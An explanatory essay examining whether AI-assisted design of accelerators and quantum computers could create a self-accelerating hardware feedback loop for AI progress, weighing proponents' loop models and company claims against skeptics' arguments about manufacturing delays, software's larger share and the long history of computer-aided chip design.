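# Can AI speed up the design of chips and quantum computers, and would that speed up AI?

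## How AI chips and quantum computers are built, and where AI could speed the work

In a hardware feedback loop, artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve computing hardware, and the improved hardware makes the next AI systems better at improving hardware. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines. Parts of this loop already exist. Engineers use AI to write and check chip designs, AI developers train their models on the resulting chips, and laboratories use AI to help build quantum computers, which calculate with the quantum states of atoms or small circuits. Researchers disagree about how large the combined effect is. Much of the disagreement depends on how much of the work of making a computer is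 thinking, how much is calculation, and how much is physically processing material.

### What progress in training depends on

An AI model of the current kind is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers, and most of the work consists of multiplying and adding big tables of them (matrices). The total count of these operations is the training compute:

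training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak speed reached × training time

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated how fast each factor in training compute grew in the largest training runs from 2018 on. Each year, these runs used about 1.69 times as many chips as the year before, the chips were 1.41 times as fast, and the runs lasted 1.53 times as long. The share of peak speed that the chips reached grew by a factor of perhaps 1.1 a year, though only 22 models had figures for it. Training compute grew a little more than fourfold a year in these data, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the rate for the most compute-intensive models at about fivefold. On a logarithmic scale, where growth factors add up, faster chips account for little more than a quarter of the combined growth in chip count, chip speed and training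 time. A developer with enough money can multiply its compute by buying more chips of the same design.

Usually the number of chips and the power of each chip increase together. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom raised its shipments of Google's TPU chips by about 65%, to roughly 800,000, between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the total compute in those shipments doubled. The larger number of chips accounts for a factor of 1.65, and more powerful chips account for the remaining factor of about 1.2.

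Better algorithms can also improve a model, and researchers put them on the same scale as hardware using effective compute, *A* × *T*, where *T* is the amount of computation used in training and *A* is how efficiently the algorithms use it, relative to some baseline. If an old method needs six units of compute to reach a certain score and a new method needs one, *A* has risen sixfold, and a developer can train as if it had six times as many chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from Epoch AI, compares models across many tests and estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves roughly sixfold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses a more cautious threefold. It multiplies this by yearly growth in compute per dollar (1.5 times) and in spending on hardware (2.5 times), gets 11.25, and rounds down to tenfold growth in effective compute each year. Using sixfold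 instead would give more than 22, so the total is known only loosely.

Any figure for effective compute also depends on the performance test chosen as the reference, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out, and on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore treats the saving from a new algorithm as a function *f*(*C*), which may change as *C* grows. The new method needs only *C*/*f*(*C*) of compute to match the old one's performance at compute *C*. In a hypothetical case from *GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of AI automation, one innovation halves the compute that a tiny network needs and cuts a gigantic network's needs tenfold. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), doubling *A* is therefore interchangeable with doubling *T* only if algorithmic progress works equally well at every scale. Effective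 compute is still the most convenient common measure for comparing a faster chip with a better training method.

### From specification to installed accelerator

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or a tensor processing unit (TPU). *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (2026) describes chip design as a series of steps in which engineers turn a written specification into increasingly exact descriptions of hardware and must preserve its meaning at each step. Electronic design automation (EDA) software does much of this translation.

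Chip design begins with architecture. Architects decide how many arithmetic units the chip will have, which number formats it will support, how much memory will sit beside the arithmetic units, and how the chip will exchange data with other chips. They set targets for performance, power and area, and use simulators to compare options. Arithmetic speed is only part of the problem, because moving data now takes more energy than computing with it (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026). The same paper, *AI+HW 2035*, a ten-year roadmap by researchers from universities and chip companies, also notes that AI changes over months and hardware over years, so architects have to guess what kind of model their chip will run.

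Engineers then write the design at register-transfer level (RTL), in a language such as Verilog. RTL code specifies which values move between the chip's registers, which are small internal stores, at each tick of the clock, and what happens to those values on the way. Writing it is also mental work, and it is similar enough to programming that large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems behind chatbots, can attempt it.

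Verification, or checking that a design meets its specification, takes both thinking and heavy computing. Engineers write tests and rules that the design must obey, run simulations, and trace each failure to its cause. Simulations show only how the design behaves on the inputs tried. Formal methods can prove that a rule holds in every case the model covers, but large designs have so many possible states that the proofs become unmanageable. Verification accounts for an estimated 60–70% of a chip's development cost and schedule, according to *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites a 2024 industry survey in which verification teams peaked at over 14 engineers on average, compared with about 12 design engineers. The design engineers also spent half their time on verification.

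The expense makes sense because mistakes found after manufacture are costly. A faulty chip may need a respin, meaning a corrected design and another manufacturing run. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) reports from the same survey that only 14% of projects had working chips on the first attempt and 75% ran late. These figures are rough because they are self-reported and a vendor sponsored the survey.

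Once the RTL is sound, software does most of the remaining work under engineers' direction. Synthesis software converts the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Layout software then decides where large blocks such as memories sit on the chip, a step called macro placement, before placing millions of smaller cells, distributing the clock signal and routing the wires. Other programs check that signals arrive in time and that the factory can print the shapes. If a check fails, the engineers may have to go back and change the RTL. Wang observes that changing one line of code for a signal that feeds many parts of the chip can disturb the layout over a wide area.

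At tape-out, the company sends the finished design to the factory. One large computing job remains: calculating the masks, the patterned plates that light passes through to print the circuit onto silicon. The chip companies NVIDIA, TSMC and Synopsys reported making specific mask calculations roughly 40 to 60 times faster. Wang warns that this doesn't make the factory itself faster, since the wafers (the discs of silicon that carry the chips) still go through the same physical steps.

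From here the work is mainly physical. The factory deposits, patterns and etches layer upon layer over a period of months. Packaging plants cut the wafer into separate chips, mount each one, often beside stacks of memory, and connect them. Testers look for manufacturing defects, and engineers run real software on the first samples at different temperatures and voltages, which requires some analysis as well as physical work. Then someone has to install the accelerators in a data centre with enough electricity, cooling and network cable. The largest AI supercomputers had more than 100,000 chips by 2025. AI can help plan and monitor these steps, for example by scheduling machines or spotting defects, but calculation cannot replace the physical processing.

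How much a faster designer helps therefore depends on how much of the schedule design occupies. If one stage takes a fraction *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster while everything else stays the same, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times faster. Wang works through a hypothetical case in which writing the design takes a fifth of the time. A twentyfold speed-up of the writing makes the project about 1.23 times faster, and even instant writing would make it only 1.25 times faster. The one-fifth is an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic, and an AI that also took over much of the verification would gain more.

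### Kernels, and two meanings of "architecture search"

A finished accelerator still needs software that uses it well. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as matrix multiplication, on an accelerator. It determines how the chip divides the operation among its arithmetic units and when it fetches data from memory. A poor kernel leaves those units waiting for data, so two developers can get very different performance from identical chips. In the formula for training compute, a better kernel usually raises the share of peak speed reached.

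Writing kernels takes thought and checking them takes computing, but neither requires manufacturing anything. Programmers can start on a simulator before the chip exists and keep improving kernels for as long as anyone uses the chip. If an AI finds a faster kernel, it can be running across installed accelerators soon after the tests pass, which makes kernels the quickest way for AI to get more out of hardware.

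The phrase "architecture search" has two meanings. For chips, it means searching through possible hardware designs, such as ones with more arithmetic units and less memory, or with wider links between the two. Designers use simulators or synthesis tools to estimate how each candidate would perform, and the best design becomes useful only after it has been verified, taped out, manufactured and installed. Neural architecture search is the automatic search for the structure of a neural network, such as the number of its layers and the connections between them. Researchers test a candidate by training it, usually at small scale, and measuring how well it does. The best network can be used in the next training run, on existing chips. In terms of effective compute, a better chip architecture raises *T* and a better network architecture raises *A*. Some projects search for a network and a chip that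 suit each other, in which case the full benefit has to wait for the chip.

### Qubits and error correction

Quantum computers work differently from ordinary chips and are not just faster versions of them. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, while a qubit can be in a combination of both. Describing the joint state of *n* qubits can take 2ⁿ numbers, but measuring them yields only *n* ordinary bits. A useful quantum algorithm therefore has to make the wrong answers cancel, much as waves do, before the measurement. Researchers know how to do this for a limited range of problems.

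Engineers make qubits from superconducting circuits, single ions held by electric fields, or neutral atoms held by laser light. Heat, stray fields and imperfect control signals disturb all three kinds. Good physical qubits have an error about once in every thousand operations, but many useful algorithms need millions or billions of operations in a row.

The remedy is error correction, which spreads one logical qubit, a reliable unit of quantum information, over many error-prone physical qubits. An ordinary computer could protect a bit by keeping three copies and taking a majority vote, but the laws of physics forbid copying an unknown quantum state. The quantum computer instead checks repeatedly whether groups of neighbouring qubits are consistent with one another, using measurements that do not reveal the stored information. An ordinary computer runs a program called a decoder, which works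 out from the failed checks what probably went wrong.

In the surface code, a widely studied scheme, a square patch with *d* data qubits along each side needs 2*d*² − 1 physical qubits in all. The logical error rate is roughly proportional to (*p*/*p*ₜ) raised to the power (*d* + 1)/2, where *p* is the physical error rate and *p*ₜ is a threshold of around 1%. With physical errors at a tenth of the threshold, enlarging the patch from *d* = 3 to *d* = 5 raises the number of physical qubits from 17 to 49 and cuts the logical error rate about tenfold. At *d* = 25, one logical qubit needs 1,249 physical qubits. Above the threshold, adding qubits raises the logical error rate.

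Error correction requires extra time as well as extra qubits. A logical operation typically takes about *d* rounds of checks, and some operations first need special states that take even longer to prepare. If one round takes a microsecond, a reasonable figure for superconducting circuits, an operation at *d* = 25 takes about 25 microseconds, so about 40,000 operations can run in sequence each second. An accelerator runs through more than a billion clock cycles a second and performs many thousands of multiplications in each. A quantum method therefore has to save an enormous number of steps to catch up. The problem size above which it finishes sooner than the best classical method is called its crossover point.

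Building such a machine takes the same mix of thinking, computing and physical work as building an accelerator. The thinking goes into devising codes and algorithms, the computing into simulating devices and decoding errors, and the physical work into making the qubits and cooling or trapping them. AI could help with the thinking and the computing, and with tuning the finished machine.

### What makes a loop, and what makes it fast

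AI can help design hardware without making AI better. If a design tool lets a company produce the same chip with fewer engineers, the company saves money but its customers get no better chip. Hardware can also improve AI without AI's help, as it did through decades of work by human engineers. A hardware feedback loop requires four steps: AI improves hardware or makes it available sooner than it would otherwise have been, AI developers obtain that hardware, their next models are more capable because of it, and those models are more useful in hardware research.

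Even a complete chain need not cause acceleration. Better chips have long run better chip-design tools, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) acknowledges. It suggests that the difference this time may be how much of the work AI takes over from people. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish an initial jump in speed, when AI first takes over the research, from continued acceleration afterwards. The jump can happen without the continued acceleration. Acceleration is self-sustaining if progress keeps getting faster without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers. This depends on how much improvement each further doubling of research effort produces.

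Two quantities describe any loop of this kind: the gain from each turn and the time each turn takes. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the second quantity the generation time, a term that biologists also use for the interval between parents and offspring. If *A* now stands for an AI system's capability, and a turn that lasts *T* years raises it from *A*₁ to *A*₂, the doubling time is

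*T* / log₂(*A*₂/*A*₁)

A loop that doubles capability every year grows as fast as one that quadruples it every two years, so a slower loop needs larger gains to keep up. In a hypothetical example, kernel improvements of 5% a month would multiply performance by about 3.2 over two years, while a new chip that took two years to arrive might only double it.

Ord argues that the time each turn of the loop takes matters separately, because no gain in capability can fully make up for delay. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who run on the computers they improve. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so speed becomes infinite after four years. This happens only because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Ord shows that if every turn must take at least some fixed minimum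 time, capability cannot become infinite by any finite date, however large the gains. It can still grow faster than exponentially for a while. Once the delay stops shrinking, a loop that multiplies capability by the same factor at each turn settles into steady exponential growth.

In Ord's examples, the generation time is decades for a successor to the most advanced chip-printing technology, months for a better way of training a model, and seconds for a change to the software around a model. Ord expects the quickest loops, which look the most explosive, to run out of gains early because each changes only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. An AI that repeatedly rewrote its surrounding software without changing the model inside might make some improvements but would then probably stall.

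## The case that AI-designed hardware will accelerate AI progress

People who expect AI and its hardware to speed each other up usually start from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good expected that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", but only on a condition that many quotations leave out, which is that the machine is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

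Good's short argument leaves a lot open. The word "machine" covers both programs and hardware. The ability to design a better machine also doesn't determine how much better it will be or how long it will take to build. And the argument starts with an AI that already outperforms people at everything, while present systems do some parts of chip design well and others badly. Later versions are attempts to fill these gaps.

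### Three feedback loops

Writing in March 2025 for Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, Davidson and colleagues split AI development into three loops. In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, training data and methods for getting more out of a trained model. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, which designs accelerators, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto silicon. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the materials and build and run the factories, so the world gets more chips as well as better ones.

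| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone would accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All AI research and engineering | About three months to train a new leading model | About 50% |
| Chip technology | All research and design at hardware companies | Many months to adapt factories and print chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | All labour in building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | About 80% |

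Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over the loops in the order the table lists them. AI companies can automate their own software research first because it happens entirely on computers, they can watch how their staff work, and they can generate the training data. They also have a reason to start there, because results come quickly. Chip research is harder to automate because much of the expertise passes from master to apprentice inside other companies, the tasks are more varied, and researchers often have to run a physical experiment to test an idea. Chip production comes last because it involves physical work all along the supply chain, and robotics has advanced slowly.

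The percentages in the table assume that AI has taken over all the work in a loop. If doubling the research effort then more than doubles the loop's output, the next doubling has more than twice the effort behind it, so it arrives sooner than the last and progress keeps accelerating. If output less than doubles, progress speeds up at first and then slows. For chip technology, the 65% rests mainly on the historical record, in which returns to research were well above this threshold. For chip production, the reasoning is that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so any improvement in the robots takes the loop over the threshold.

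The loops can also work together, so Davidson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intelligence explosion. A software explosion needs only the software loop. An AI-technology explosion combines the software and chip-technology loops, and they give it about a 75% chance of accelerating. A full-stack explosion uses all three loops, and they give it about 90%. If the loops were independent and one success were enough, the chances would be higher, at roughly 83% and 97%. They therefore seem to expect the loops to succeed or fail together, as would happen if, for example, AI proved a poor substitute for human researchers in general.

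The authors call their numbers very rough. They exclude regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, which they accept make acceleration less likely overall. The percentages also don't cover whether or when AI will be able to do all the work in a loop. A reader who thought there was a 50% chance of AI gaining that ability, and accepted the 65%, would put the chance of a self-sustaining chip technology loop at about a third, before allowing for regulation.

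### Better chips without robots

The chip technology loop doesn't need robots because it improves the chips that existing factories make. If a factory that makes a million chips a year switches to a design that is twice as fast, it adds as much computing power each year as two such factories did before. People can keep operating the equipment, so AI only has to do the thinking.

Without robots, human technicians would have to run the experiments that new manufacturing methods require. How much the loop depends on their work varies across chip technology. A factory can often start printing a new chip design without delay. A new generation of ASML's machines takes longer because workers have to build and install them first, and basic materials science can take longer still. Davidson and colleagues don't think the slowest part determines the overall pace, because they expect the quick parts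 to be automated first and the resulting AI to help shorten the slower ones. They also think design work and ASML's research contribute more to progress than basic materials science does.

This loop could matter even if software progress stalls. Better chips raise effective compute, so developers could train larger models with existing methods and run more copies of them as researchers. If the software loop were slightly too weak to sustain acceleration by itself, the extra gain from chips might be enough for the two loops to sustain it together.

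Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. In a gradual scenario, software and chip technology together are too weak to accelerate progress, which begins at about its 2020–2024 pace. Robots and new factories then speed it up until effective compute doubles within months or less. In a bumpy scenario, software research rapidly raises effective compute about a thousandfold and then slows down, and hardware brings a second acceleration later. In a rapid scenario, the software burst is a millionfold or more and produces AI good enough to cut the delays in chipmaking, so hardware starts driving growth before progress has noticeably slowed. This scenario depends heavily on AI shortening those delays, because they initially last many months or years.

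Hardware can also speed up AI by raising AI companies' income, which they can spend on more chips. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes a company that doubles its computing power. The company can then run twice as many AI workers, which together should earn almost twice as much. It also has twice as much compute for training, so the workers become more capable and each earns more. The company spends the income on chips, and because chips have improved in the meantime, doubling its spending more than doubles its computing power.

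80,000 Hours considers the evidence for this loop stronger than the evidence for the software loop, and thinks it could transform the economy over five to 20 years even without superintelligence. According to estimates it took from Epoch AI in late 2025, leading AI companies multiplied their computing power by three or four each year and their revenue by four or five. This growth fits the argument, but it would also occur if customers were just discovering a new product, in which case revenue growth would slow once most of them had it. 80,000 Hours notes that competition, or a falling value of additional AI, could also hold revenue down. The first rounds of this loop don't require AI to design anything. It becomes a hardware feedback loop only when companies assign their AI workers to chips, which 80,000 Hours expects them to do because chips would be so profitable.

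### Who would gain power

Who controls AI progress depends partly on which feedback loop drives it. In a software explosion, Davidson and colleagues expect power to go to whoever already owns the most AI chips and the best algorithms. Most AI computing power and most leading developers are in the United States. A large enough explosion could put one country, or even one company, far ahead of all others.

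An AI-technology explosion would still favour the owners of chips and algorithms, but they would need continuing help from the semiconductor industry. That would give indirect power to semiconductor companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. A full-stack explosion would also require mines, building firms and power stations, and would spread power most widely. Davidson and colleagues think it would be more likely to involve China and Gulf states such as Saudi Arabia, which can expand industry quickly and have more permissive rules. They suggest that authoritarian governments might have a general advantage.

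The idea is that suppliers have influence when progress would stop without them, so their influence also depends on timing. If a large software explosion came first, a company might gain a decisive lead using chips it already owned, before its suppliers could bargain.

### How companies describe the loop

Several companies now present a version of the loop as their strategy. OpenAI (2026) described a "flywheel" when it announced Jalapeño, an accelerator for running language models that it developed with the chip company Broadcom. Better infrastructure makes computing more efficient, which allows better training and more capable models. Those models make better products, which bring in more customers and revenue to spend on the next generation of infrastructure. This loop works mostly through money, but the announcement also describes a more direct one, in which OpenAI's models sped up parts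 of the chip's design and so helped improve the hardware that will run later models. OpenAI did not say how much time the models saved.

Google reports that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, proposed a circuit that engineers put into the next generation of TPUs. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), chief scientist Jeff Dean called this an example of "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that every TPU generation since 2020 has used layouts from AlphaChip, an older Google system for macro placement, and that these chips make it possible to scale up AI models enormously. Both accounts describe AI contributing to a chip that AI developers then use, but neither estimates how much less capable Google's later models would have been without that contribution.

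AlphaChip's creators, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, have since founded Ricursive Intelligence. In its description for DAC, a chip design conference, the company says it is "closing the loop between AI and the hardware that fuels it", with artificial superintelligence as the goal. It raised $300 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $4 billion, from investors including NVIDIA's venture capital arm, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that represented the company.

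The founders explain their reasoning in Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, an interview by one of their investors. Mirhoseini argues that AI methods change much faster than companies can design chips, so nobody can properly design a model and a chip for each other. If AI made chip design fast enough, developers could get chips suited to their latest models. The extra effective compute would bring the next generation of AI sooner, and that AI could design better chips. Goldie points out that today's leading accelerators descend from graphics chips, which happened to be good at multiplying matrices, and thinks a closer match would bring large gains. The company plans to sell first to existing chip designers. Later it wants to supply chips to any company with enough computing to do, so that those companies wouldn't need hundreds or thousands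 of their own designers.

Goldie also reports that AlphaChip laid out more of each successive TPU and outperformed the alternatives by a growing margin, because it had trained on more chip blocks. This is good evidence that a design tool can improve by training on more examples. But the founders don't attribute the improvement to faster TPUs, so it isn't evidence that AI-designed chips have led to better design tools.

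Ricursive's case is strongest if chip design is the main constraint on AI. Goldie makes roughly that claim in Semicon Leaders Asia's *Ricursive Intelligence Raises $300M in Series A Funding*, where she says hardware dictates the pace of AI progress. Hardware in general has mattered a great deal, but in Epoch AI's data, faster chips contributed only about a quarter of the growth in training compute. Quicker design would have to raise that contribution considerably, for example by producing chips much better suited to particular models.

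In a document published with its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that recent models can accelerate their own development, and that it had therefore limited how well Claude helps with requests aimed at developing frontier language models (quoted in Willison 2026, a software developer's blog). Its examples of such requests include accelerator design and training software. So a leading developer considers this kind of help valuable enough to restrict, though the passage doesn't separate AI's contribution to chips from its contribution to software.

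### The quantum version

A similar argument for quantum computers is that AI helps engineers build them sooner, and the computers then help to train AI or search for better solutions. In *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (2026), Caltech physicist Maria Spiropulu and Hartmut Neven, who founded Google's quantum computing laboratory, call this a virtuous cycle. They note that AI already helps to decode errors and could do more to design, tune and inspect quantum processors.

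Tomašev, McClean and Bausch (2026), of Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI, point out in *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* that small improvements of this kind can have large effects. Once the physical error rate is below the threshold, error correction magnifies any further reduction. In a surface code of distance 25, halving the physical error rate divides the logical error rate by about 2¹³, or roughly 8,000. AI that helped engineers make slightly better qubits could therefore greatly reduce the number of qubits a useful machine needs.

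The most ambitious claim about the other half of the cycle concerns training. Spiropulu and Neven consider a network with about as many adjustable numbers as training examples, *n* of each. Pushing every example through the network in each of *t* passes takes effort proportional to *t* × *n*². They cite a quantum algorithm for certain wide and deep networks that would need effort proportional to only

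*n* + *t* × log(*n*)

The first term is for encoding the data in a quantum state, which has to happen only once. With a trillion examples and ten passes, the ordinary method takes on the order of 10²⁵ steps and the quantum method about 10¹², ignoring constant factors and the slowness of each quantum step. Developers could also reuse the encoded data to train further models with little extra computation.

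The saving depends on quantum random access memory, a device that would let a quantum computer look up many stored items in superposition. Spiropulu and Neven acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build one that is fast, reliable and affordable at this scale. Tomašev and colleagues are more reserved about the whole family of methods, writing that quantum linear algebra has so far produced no known exponential speed-up on a specific problem when every step is counted, including loading the data and reading out the answer.

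Quantum computers might also speed up search. Training a network is a search for good settings, and engineers face many similar problems. According to Spiropulu and Neven, a quantum computer can find equally good solutions to many classes of optimisation problem in quadratically fewer steps, so a million steps become about a thousand. For a few problems the saving is exponential. An AI system with access to such a machine would then have better solutions to work with than its rivals. Tomašev and colleagues agree that an advantage in training would be immensely valuable, but add that very large advantages require special structure in the problem, and researchers mostly don't yet know which structures qualify.

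Tomašev and colleagues expect quantum computers to help AI indirectly at first, by generating training data. A quantum computer could simulate molecules and materials that are too hard for ordinary computers to simulate and difficult to measure in a laboratory, and an ordinary AI model could learn from the results. This could in turn improve quantum hardware. Physicists still debate the origin of tiny defects that disturb superconducting qubits, and better models of the materials might help engineers avoid them. This feedback loop seems more plausible in the near term than one that depends on quantum training, because it doesn't require loading trillions of examples into a quantum computer. However, it would first benefit AI for chemistry and materials rather than AI in general.

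Quantinuum, a company that builds quantum computers from trapped ions, goes further in *Quantum Computers Will Make AI Better* (2025) and predicts that quantum computing will dramatically lower the cost of AI. The company reports that a quantum network with only four qubits classified film reviews as well as ordinary networks did, and that its machine used 30,000 times less energy than a supercomputer on random circuit sampling, a standard test of quantum computers. The first result is a tie on a small task, and AI developers don't need random circuit sampling, so neither result shows that a large model could be trained more cheaply.

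Quantinuum has also built a small loop. The Quantum Insider's *Quantinuum Explains How AI-Guided Quantum System Could Solve Molecular Problems* (2025) describes how data from a quantum computer trains an AI model, which proposes better quantum circuits, which produce more data. Each round improves the circuits for a chemistry calculation but doesn't change the quantum computer itself. Proponents of the full cycle expect it to take much longer. Spiropulu and Neven predict that AI will have merged with quantum computing by the 2050s, when the field of AI turns a hundred.

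### What the argument needs

For better chips to produce self-sustaining acceleration, the following have to be true:

1. AI comes to do nearly all of the thinking in chip research and design.
2. A shortage of that thinking is the main thing holding back better chips, more than experiments or factory work.
3. AI developers can get the new chips in large numbers, and soon enough to affect their next models.
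4. More effective compute continues to make AI more capable, including at hardware research.
5. Each doubling of research effort more than doubles the performance that results, and physical limits are far enough away for this to continue.
6. Regulation, conflict and shortages of money or electricity don't stop the process.

The speed of progress could jump temporarily without the fifth premise, and smaller gains need only partial automation. The loop through money also requires revenue to keep up with spending on chips. The quantum version needs large, error-corrected machines. It also needs at least one task that matters to AI developers and is large enough for a quantum computer to finish it faster than a classical one, including the time to load the data and read out the answer.

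## The case that hardware feedback will be slow or weak

People who doubt that AI-designed hardware will speed up AI much have several reasons, which are compatible with one another. Some expect AI to become an excellent chip designer but think chip factories will limit the gains. Others expect AI to advance very quickly but think nearly all of the advance will come from software. Still others point out that computers have helped design computers for decades, yet progress has stayed steady.

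### Physical steps set the pace

Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, think AI progress might keep accelerating, and that AI could improve chip designs and manufacturing processes for its successors. But they expect developments that require handling matter, such as making better AI chips, to dampen this self-improvement, because such work "cannot be sped up arbitrarily". Even AI systems doing research at superhuman speed would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

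An AI company can use an improved model in its own research almost immediately, while most hardware improvements depend on years of manufacturing and construction, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. The paper therefore deals mainly with software.

By Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. Suppose a new chip needs 18 months of design and then 18 months of manufacture and installation. If AI makes the design work ten times faster, the total falls from 36 months to just under 20. Each further speed-up saves less time. Another tenfold gain would save only about seven weeks, and even instant design would still leave 18 months of manufacture and installation.

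One reply is that a fast designer could spend the same 18 months making a better chip instead of finishing early. If a turn of the loop takes three years and each new chip is twice as fast as the last, speed doubles every three years. If AI made each new chip eight times as fast as the last, speed would double every year on average, without any change at the factory. But it isn't obvious where an eightfold gain would come from. A better design can make better use of a factory's transistors, but at some point larger gains require a new manufacturing process, and developing one takes physical experiments.

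Companies can also start designing the next chip while the last one is still in the factory, so a long production time need not mean a long gap between chips. But then each design begins before the previous chip is available to run better AI designers, which weakens the feedback. Davidson and colleagues answer that AI would shorten the physical steps too. How much it could shorten them depends on what takes up the lead time in chipmaking.

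### Software matters more and comes first

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were ahead of all earlier models. Outsiders have typically overestimated how much compute this training used. The figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first, according to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Vladimir Nesov comments there that the largest models, such as Claude Fable, could have used more, since the figure applies only to "most" of the models.

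If models improved this much without enormous training runs, faster chips can't explain most of the improvement. Growth rates collected by Genewein and colleagues give a rough estimate of hardware's share. On a logarithmic scale, the yearly 1.5-fold improvement in computing per dollar accounts for 17% of the growth in effective compute if algorithms improve threefold a year, and 13% if they improve sixfold. If AI doubled the pace of hardware improvement, so that each year a dollar bought 2.25 times as much computing as the year before, effective compute would double only 13–17% more often.

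"Software" here includes training data, which may matter more than model design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on different combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data cut the compute needed to reach a given test score by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, one ten-millionth of Kaplan's figure, so the relative contributions of data and design may be different in leading models.

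AI is also already speeding up software research. Anthropic's engineers now produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average in 2021–2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The amount of code is a poor measure of progress, but METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, also looked at the results in a November 2026 report on Anthropic, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It thought AI's own research work probably caused most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

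A person who accepts this evidence can expect a very fast takeoff and still expect hardware to contribute little to it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. Most new chips take more than a year to get from first sketch to data centre, so during such a takeoff AI would run almost entirely on chips that people had mostly designed, and AI-designed hardware would arrive afterwards.

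But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with the importance of algorithms, because researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Ten times as much labour makes progress about 3.5 times faster if the number of chips stays the same, and ten times faster if the number of chips also grows tenfold. METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that companies have good reason to give researchers more computing power as they become more productive, and that accounting for this reduces AI's share to less than half.

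Some algorithms also need large training runs to be worthwhile. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example: mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each input, might save 10% of the compute in a small run and 75% in one 100,000 times larger. A developer whose supply of chips stopped growing would miss some of these gains. Davidson thinks this would slow software progress only slightly, because AI companies probably measure their algorithms every few months, so growth in the size of training runs would contribute little to their estimates.

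These points make chips more important to AI research than we would guess from the 13–17%. They add less to the case for a hardware feedback loop, because a company can get more computing power by buying or renting ordinary accelerators, whether or not AI helped design them. The loop is more likely to matter if software progress slows before AI can do everything, or if ordinary accelerators stop being enough. Genewein and colleagues warn that in larger systems, moving data between chips and memory can take most of the time. Buying more of the same chips would then help less and less, and better hardware designs would matter more.

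### The loop is decades old

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay written when AI could do little more in AI research than routine coding, gives chip design as an example of feedback that never ran out of control. Chip designers depend on demanding software, and better chips run that software better. Teaching is another example, since teachers train the next generation of teachers but education doesn't improve faster and faster.

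This argument is strongest when applied to forecasts. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, and for much of that time engineers were using computers to design the next computers. The trend therefore already includes the feedback, and a forecaster who extends it and then adds a bonus for AI-assisted design may be counting the same help twice. The industry might need AI just to keep up its usual pace. The essay compares AI to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the very expensive method of printing the finest circuits, which kept chips improving but didn't make them improve faster. On this view, evidence of a speedup would have to show that chips are improving faster than they used to, not just that AI helped to design them.

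Feedback can also exist but be too weak to sustain itself. In another of the essay's examples, a manufacturer that spends $10 million a year on production pays $5 million for research that makes the process 3% more efficient. This saves only $300,000 a year, so the research takes more than 16 years to pay for itself, and the savings can't finance research at an increasing rate.
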